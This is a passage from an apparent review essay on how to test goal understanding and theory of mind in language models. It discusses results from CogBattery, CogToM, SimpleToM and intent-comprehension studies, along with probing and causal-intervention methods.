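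*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent data. It tested 54 open models from 23 families on written versions of 13 psychological tasks, sorted into five groups such as working memory and social reasoning. A single dimension accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in scores, and it correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. After the researchers removed the effect of size, the leading dimension still accounted for 27 per cent.

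They then tested whether the task groups helped predict models' scores. Leaving out one model family at a time, they predicted its score on each task from a general dimension based on the other twelve families. Adding the family's scores on other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3 per cent, with an interval from a 6 per cent increase to a 6 per cent reduction. About 15 per cent of random groupings reduced it at least as much. Simulations suggested that this comparison would usually have detected groups as distinct as those in one human sample. A label such as "social reasoning" was therefore little help in predicting which scores would be correlated.

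None of the 13 tasks tests goal understanding, and only two belong to the social group. The result therefore doesn't show that goal tests would fail to agree, but an evaluator can't assume they would. A useful study would need several goal tests, some equally hard tests without agents, and many model families, because related models resemble one another and don't count as independent samples. With 54 independent models, a correlation of about 0.27 would be statistically significant at the usual threshold, but with 23 it would have to reach about 0.41.

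Tests of this kind often disagree in people too. *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* reports minimal correlations among varied tasks in preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, concluded that theory of mind may not be a single ability, and proposed checking whether tasks agree with one another in both people and models. The psychologist Hannes Rakoczy, quoted in *evoprag 2022 handout* (2022), says that tests that ask children directly about false beliefs agree well with one another, while the indirect tests designed for infants do not.

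Noise explains some of the disagreement between tests in people. An observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.80 and each test has a reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation will be only about 0.32. Infant tests are especially prone to this problem because a task that nearly every toddler passes leaves few real differences to measure. Noise explains less of the disagreement in models. In Hou's data, reliability was at least 0.87 on every task but one, yet the working-memory tasks correlated only 0.08 on average across models, compared with 0.32 in people.

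Another approach is to give one model two tasks that have the same logic and different content. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, did this with an OpenAI model from 2024. In one task, a character chooses between a box of fruit nearby and a basket of fruit about 50 steps away. In the other, the character is at a film festival and chooses between a screening in 5 minutes and one in 90. Each combination of likes, beliefs and facts in the first has a counterpart in the second. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers to matching questions:

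| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| What the character believes | 0.78 |
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |
| What the character likes | 0.18 |

The last row comes closest to measuring goal understanding, and it has the worst result. But the two tasks may be less equivalent than they look. A character who takes the nearer option reveals little about their tastes, so the answer depends on prior beliefs, and people may reasonably have different priors about apples and romantic films. The researchers compared GPT-4o with rule-based models of human reasoning, which treat the two tasks identically. They did not report human answers to both tasks, so it is unclear how far a correlation of 0.18 falls below the correlation for people.

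### Passing the late task and failing the early one

Children acquire abilities in a fairly regular order, but *CogToM* found that models' scores often don't follow it. GPT-5.1 scored 62 per cent on a task about seeing and knowing, which children master early, and 96 per cent on one about hidden emotions, which they master later. An older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71 per cent on six tasks listed in the order children master them. *CogToM* concludes that models probably achieve a "simulated" theory of mind by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have.

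The obvious reply is that a language model would be expected to learn things in a different order from children because it learns from different material, whether or not the ability is real. Children see and hear for years before they can follow a story about someone who smiles at a disappointing present. A language model learns from stories from the start, and stories describe hidden feelings far more often than whether someone who hasn't looked in a box knows what is in it. Muchovej and colleagues note that theory of mind differs between children and adults and between species, and varies somewhat across cultures, so a model could have a version of its own.

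This reply works less well when one ability depends on another. Hiding disappointment behind a smile makes sense only because other people learn what you feel by looking at your face. A model with no idea that seeing leads to knowing should have trouble explaining the smile. If it succeeds anyway, it has probably learned that people in such stories smile to be polite. GPT-5.1 does have some idea, since it scored above the 25 per cent that guessing would give on the early task. An evaluator could learn more by changing the late task so that the person who gave the present is on the telephone and can't see the smile. A model that still offers smiling as a way to hide disappointment is relying on the pattern it learned from such stories.

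The percentages are also not on a common scale. Two tasks can differ by 34 points because one has more tempting wrong options, and *CogToM* did not give its questions to children, so it has no children's scores for comparison. The 96 per cent is somewhat uncertain too, because the human annotators agreed with each other on only 86 per cent of the draft questions about hidden emotions, most of which GPT-5.1 had written. For now, the result is better evidence of a specific weakness than of a general inability. The weakness matters for goals because what an agent is trying to do often depends on what it has seen. Pi and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4, which failed to infer that a woman looking at a transparent container knew what was in it.

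The order in which abilities appear during a model's own training doesn't depend on comparisons with children. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of two families of open models, Olmo 2 and Pythia, saved at different points in training. The models read short stories in which one character puts something away and another moves it, with or without the first character seeing. They then completed a sentence about where the first character thinks it is or goes to get it. The researchers also asked plain questions about the story, such as where the object was at the end.

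The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo models or less, stayed at chance regardless of size, as did the smallest Olmo model. Only the two larger Olmo models improved, late in the first stage of training, and by then the largest could already answer correctly where objects were. This order fits real understanding, since working out who is wrong about an object's location requires keeping track of the object, but it also fits models simply learning easy questions before hard ones.

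At the end of that stage, however, the two larger models did better than chance on false beliefs when the sentence contained "thinks", and worse than chance when it didn't. The word seems to have biased the largest model towards answering with the object's old location, because it had the same effect when the character knew about the move, and even when the character had moved the object. This model could usually identify who had moved the object, but not who had put it in its first location. Later training on example conversations and human preferences improved its answers to the sentences without "thinks" but did not remove the bias.

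Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 stories to 17 open models. According to Rivière and colleagues, Kouwenhoven's team also found that Olmo 2 became competent at grammar much earlier in training than at false beliefs. Researchers could also track goal understanding during training, by checking whether a model learns to report that Marta's door ended up shut before it learns to say what she wanted.

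### The errors a mechanism should make

In 2022 the comparative psychologist Alex Taylor and three colleagues recommended a shift towards what they called signature testing. Many processes can produce the same success, so researchers should look for the errors, biases and limits that only one of them would produce.

In a well-known example from research on infants' sense of number, Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser put crackers one at a time into two containers while infants watched, then let each infant crawl to one. The infants chose the larger number when the options were two and three, but chose at random between two and four. An infant who estimated amounts would find two against four easier than two against three, because the difference is larger. The failure makes sense if infants keep track of each cracker separately and lose track after three, which a success could not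 have shown as clearly.

The maze experiment by Baker and colleagues provides a pattern of judgments to look for when testing goal inference. An observer who infers goals by assuming efficient plans should stay undecided between two goals while both require the same route, and should change its judgment when the routes separate. Answers based on the latest move will sometimes change at other points. An evaluator can ask a model about the goal after every step and see which pattern its answers follow. If they follow neither, the errors may still suggest a third process, as they did when small networks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark predicted that a shape would go to whichever object was closer.

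A model can show the same effect as people without sharing their signature. In one of Hou's tasks, the subject sees a series of letters and has to say whether each matches the letter two places back. People are sometimes fooled by lures, which match an earlier letter in a different position. Models were fooled by lures too, but they also wrongly labelled as matches 33 per cent of ordinary letters, which matched nothing relevant, compared with 7 per cent for people. A researcher who looked only at the difference between lures and ordinary letters would have reported a human-like effect.

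Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, fitted rival strategies to players' choices in a game. Each player was an employee deciding each round whether to work or shirk, while a computerised employer decided whether to inspect. One strategy is to repeat choices that have been rewarded. Another is to track the employer's habits, and a third is to also anticipate how the employer will react to the player's own choices. The third strategy fitted people's choices best. GPT-5's earnings did not differ significantly from people's.

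Three older models earned more when the researchers made them predict the employer's choice first:

| Model | Average points, plain prompt | Average points, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

Only GPT-4.1 can have gained much from predicting what the employer would do. The other two models improved even though their predictions were no better than guesses. They may have improved because the new prompt made their play less repetitive and so harder to exploit, and groups that switched more often between working and shirking did earn more. From the score alone, the prompt would have seemed to help all three models understand the employer.

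### From naming a goal to acting on it

A model that can say what someone wants or knows may still fail to use that information to predict or judge their behavior. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models with short stories in which a character lacks some information. In such a story, a shopper might carry a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. One question asks whether she knows that the milk is sour, another what she will do next, and a third whether what she did was reasonable. The leading models of 2024 did much better on the first question than on the other two.

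Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured the gap in three smaller models and tried to close it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, was right about what the character knew in 99.4 per cent of stories. The table shows how it did on the other two questions:

| What the model received | Predicting behaviour | Judging behaviour |
|---|---|---|
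| The story and the question | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| The same, with a solved question from a similar story | 66.0% | 14.0% |

Guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent, so a model that scores 29 per cent is systematically choosing the wrong one. It may be predicting what someone who knew about the sour milk would do, even though it has just answered that the shopper does not know. Its average score over the three kinds of question is 51.5 per cent, which looks like guessing and hides both the near-perfect results and the systematic errors.

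Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score for predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent, and adding brief extra training raised it to 69.7. So the model had failed partly because it did not use information it could supply when asked. But 63 per cent is only 13 points better than guessing, and the reminder gives the model part of what the question was meant to test. Saxena and colleagues say that such recovery does not prove the model had the necessary knowledge all along. The solved example also made the judgments worse, so the model's general understanding of the characters had not improved.

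The gap varies across models and tests. On *SimpleToM* it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models. On another test it was under 9 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025) draws a related distinction between predicting what a partner will do and adapting to that partner. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues found that a model can be good at either without being good at the other, even when the partner follows a very simple rule.

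Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o's consistency without using a human standard. They asked it to infer a character's likes or beliefs from an action, then checked whether it would predict the same action from those likes or beliefs. Any account of someone's behaviour should pass this test, even a wrong one. If an observer thinks a man crossed the room because he hates apples, the observer should expect a man who hates apples to cross the room. GPT-4o's answers often failed the test. The check also suits goals well. A tester can ask the model what Marta wants, then start a fresh session, state the goal it gave, and ask what she will do with the book.

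### What a user wants and how they put it

For a deployed model, the goals that matter most are its users'. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) propose that a model that understands a request should give similar answers however the user words it, and different answers when the user wants something different. They wrote 24 questions that call for a numerical estimate, on subjects such as travel and personal finance, and made 12 versions of each by changing a detail like the user's income. To vary the wording, they translated each question through a chain of languages and back into English. Five open models answered every version many times.

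The researchers divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares that add up to one: variation due to intent, variation due to wording, and the remainder, which appears even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model gives average answers of 10 and 14 to two wordings of one request, and 20 and 24 to two wordings of another. The requests average 12 and 22, each 5 away from the overall mean of 17, so intent contributes a variance of 5², or 25. Each wording is 2 away from its request's average, so wording contributes 2², or 4. If answers to an identical prompt have a variance of 21, the total is 50, and the shares are 50 per cent for intent, 8 per cent for wording and 42 per cent for the remainder.

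Intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in answers from the two smallest models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and about 50 per cent in the three larger ones. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The smaller models varied so much from one answer to the next that neither intent nor wording made much difference.

These percentages depend on the questions as well as the model. If the second request in the example had averaged 32 instead of 22, with everything else the same, the share for intent would have been 80 per cent. The five models answered the same questions, so their percentages can fairly be compared, but 50 per cent has no meaning as a pass mark. The method also doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model that is consistently wrong can score well.

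"Intent" here is narrower than a goal. When a user gives a different income, the difference is written in the prompt, and the model only has to respond to it. Goal understanding would show more clearly if the request did not state the goal. For example, a user might paste in three failed attempts at a formula and ask about the third error message. A model that had inferred the formula's purpose could suggest a simpler formula.

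A child's task has what psychologists call predictive validity if a model's score on it predicts how well the model handles a request whose purpose is unstated. Neither Saxena and colleagues nor Kunievsky and Evans gave their models a failed-attempt task, so their results don't show whether that kind of task has predictive validity. Trott and colleagues describe theory of mind tests as poor predictors of people's social behaviour, so the human evidence gives little ground for confidence. To find out, researchers could score many models on a set of child-derived goal tasks, then measure how often each model identifies the unstated purpose behind real requests. The task scores would have to predict this better than a general benchmark does. Until someone shows that they do, a high score on Meltzoff's task is a poor reason to trust an assistant with vague instructions.

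### Looking inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from what models write. Hu and colleagues warn that companies can use new test items to update their models, which makes the models appear more sophisticated without changing the underlying computation. With an open model, researchers can examine that computation directly.

The simplest check is to look at the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Hou and colleagues measured how well models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.71 for people, while the models' probabilities for the answer options scored about 0.70. So the models contained information about their own accuracy that was missing from their stated confidence. They could also contain information about goals that their answers don't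 show.

Probing examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. Researchers record the activations for many stories and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict from them something each story implies, such as whether a character wants the door open or shut. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations carry that information.

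Even if a probe can read a character's goal from the model's activations, the model may not use that information. The activations also carry information about the words in the story, so if every character who wants the door open is holding a book, the probe may have learned to detect books. Researchers can check for this with the same minimal pairs they use to control a written test. A probe trained on stories about Marta's attempts to open the door should give a different answer for the story about her accident, and should still work when the story is about a drawer. Researchers can also train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on the training stories, this kind of probe can memorise them, and the first probe's success on those stories is weak evidence about the model.

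Causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change the activations in the direction that the probe associates with "shut" and see whether the answer changes. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang used both probing and intervention to study beliefs. Simple probes could read from a model's activations whether a belief was true or false from a character's point of view, and altering those activations changed how well the model answered questions about beliefs. The nearest result for goals comes from *Video-Only ToM*, which adjusted internal signals. That adjustment also targeted visual attention, so the result does not isolate a representation of the goal.

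A successful intervention can also be misleading. If changing the activations makes the model output "shut" instead of "open", the researchers may have found only the activations that produce that word. Changing a representation of Marta's goal should have wider effects. The model should also predict that she will take the book away, and it should stop offering to find her a heavier one, but its description of what she has done so far should stay the same.

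The model also does not need a special mechanism for goals. Sahin and colleagues concluded that language models solve a classic false-belief task with mechanisms that serve many other purposes, and goal understanding could work the same way.
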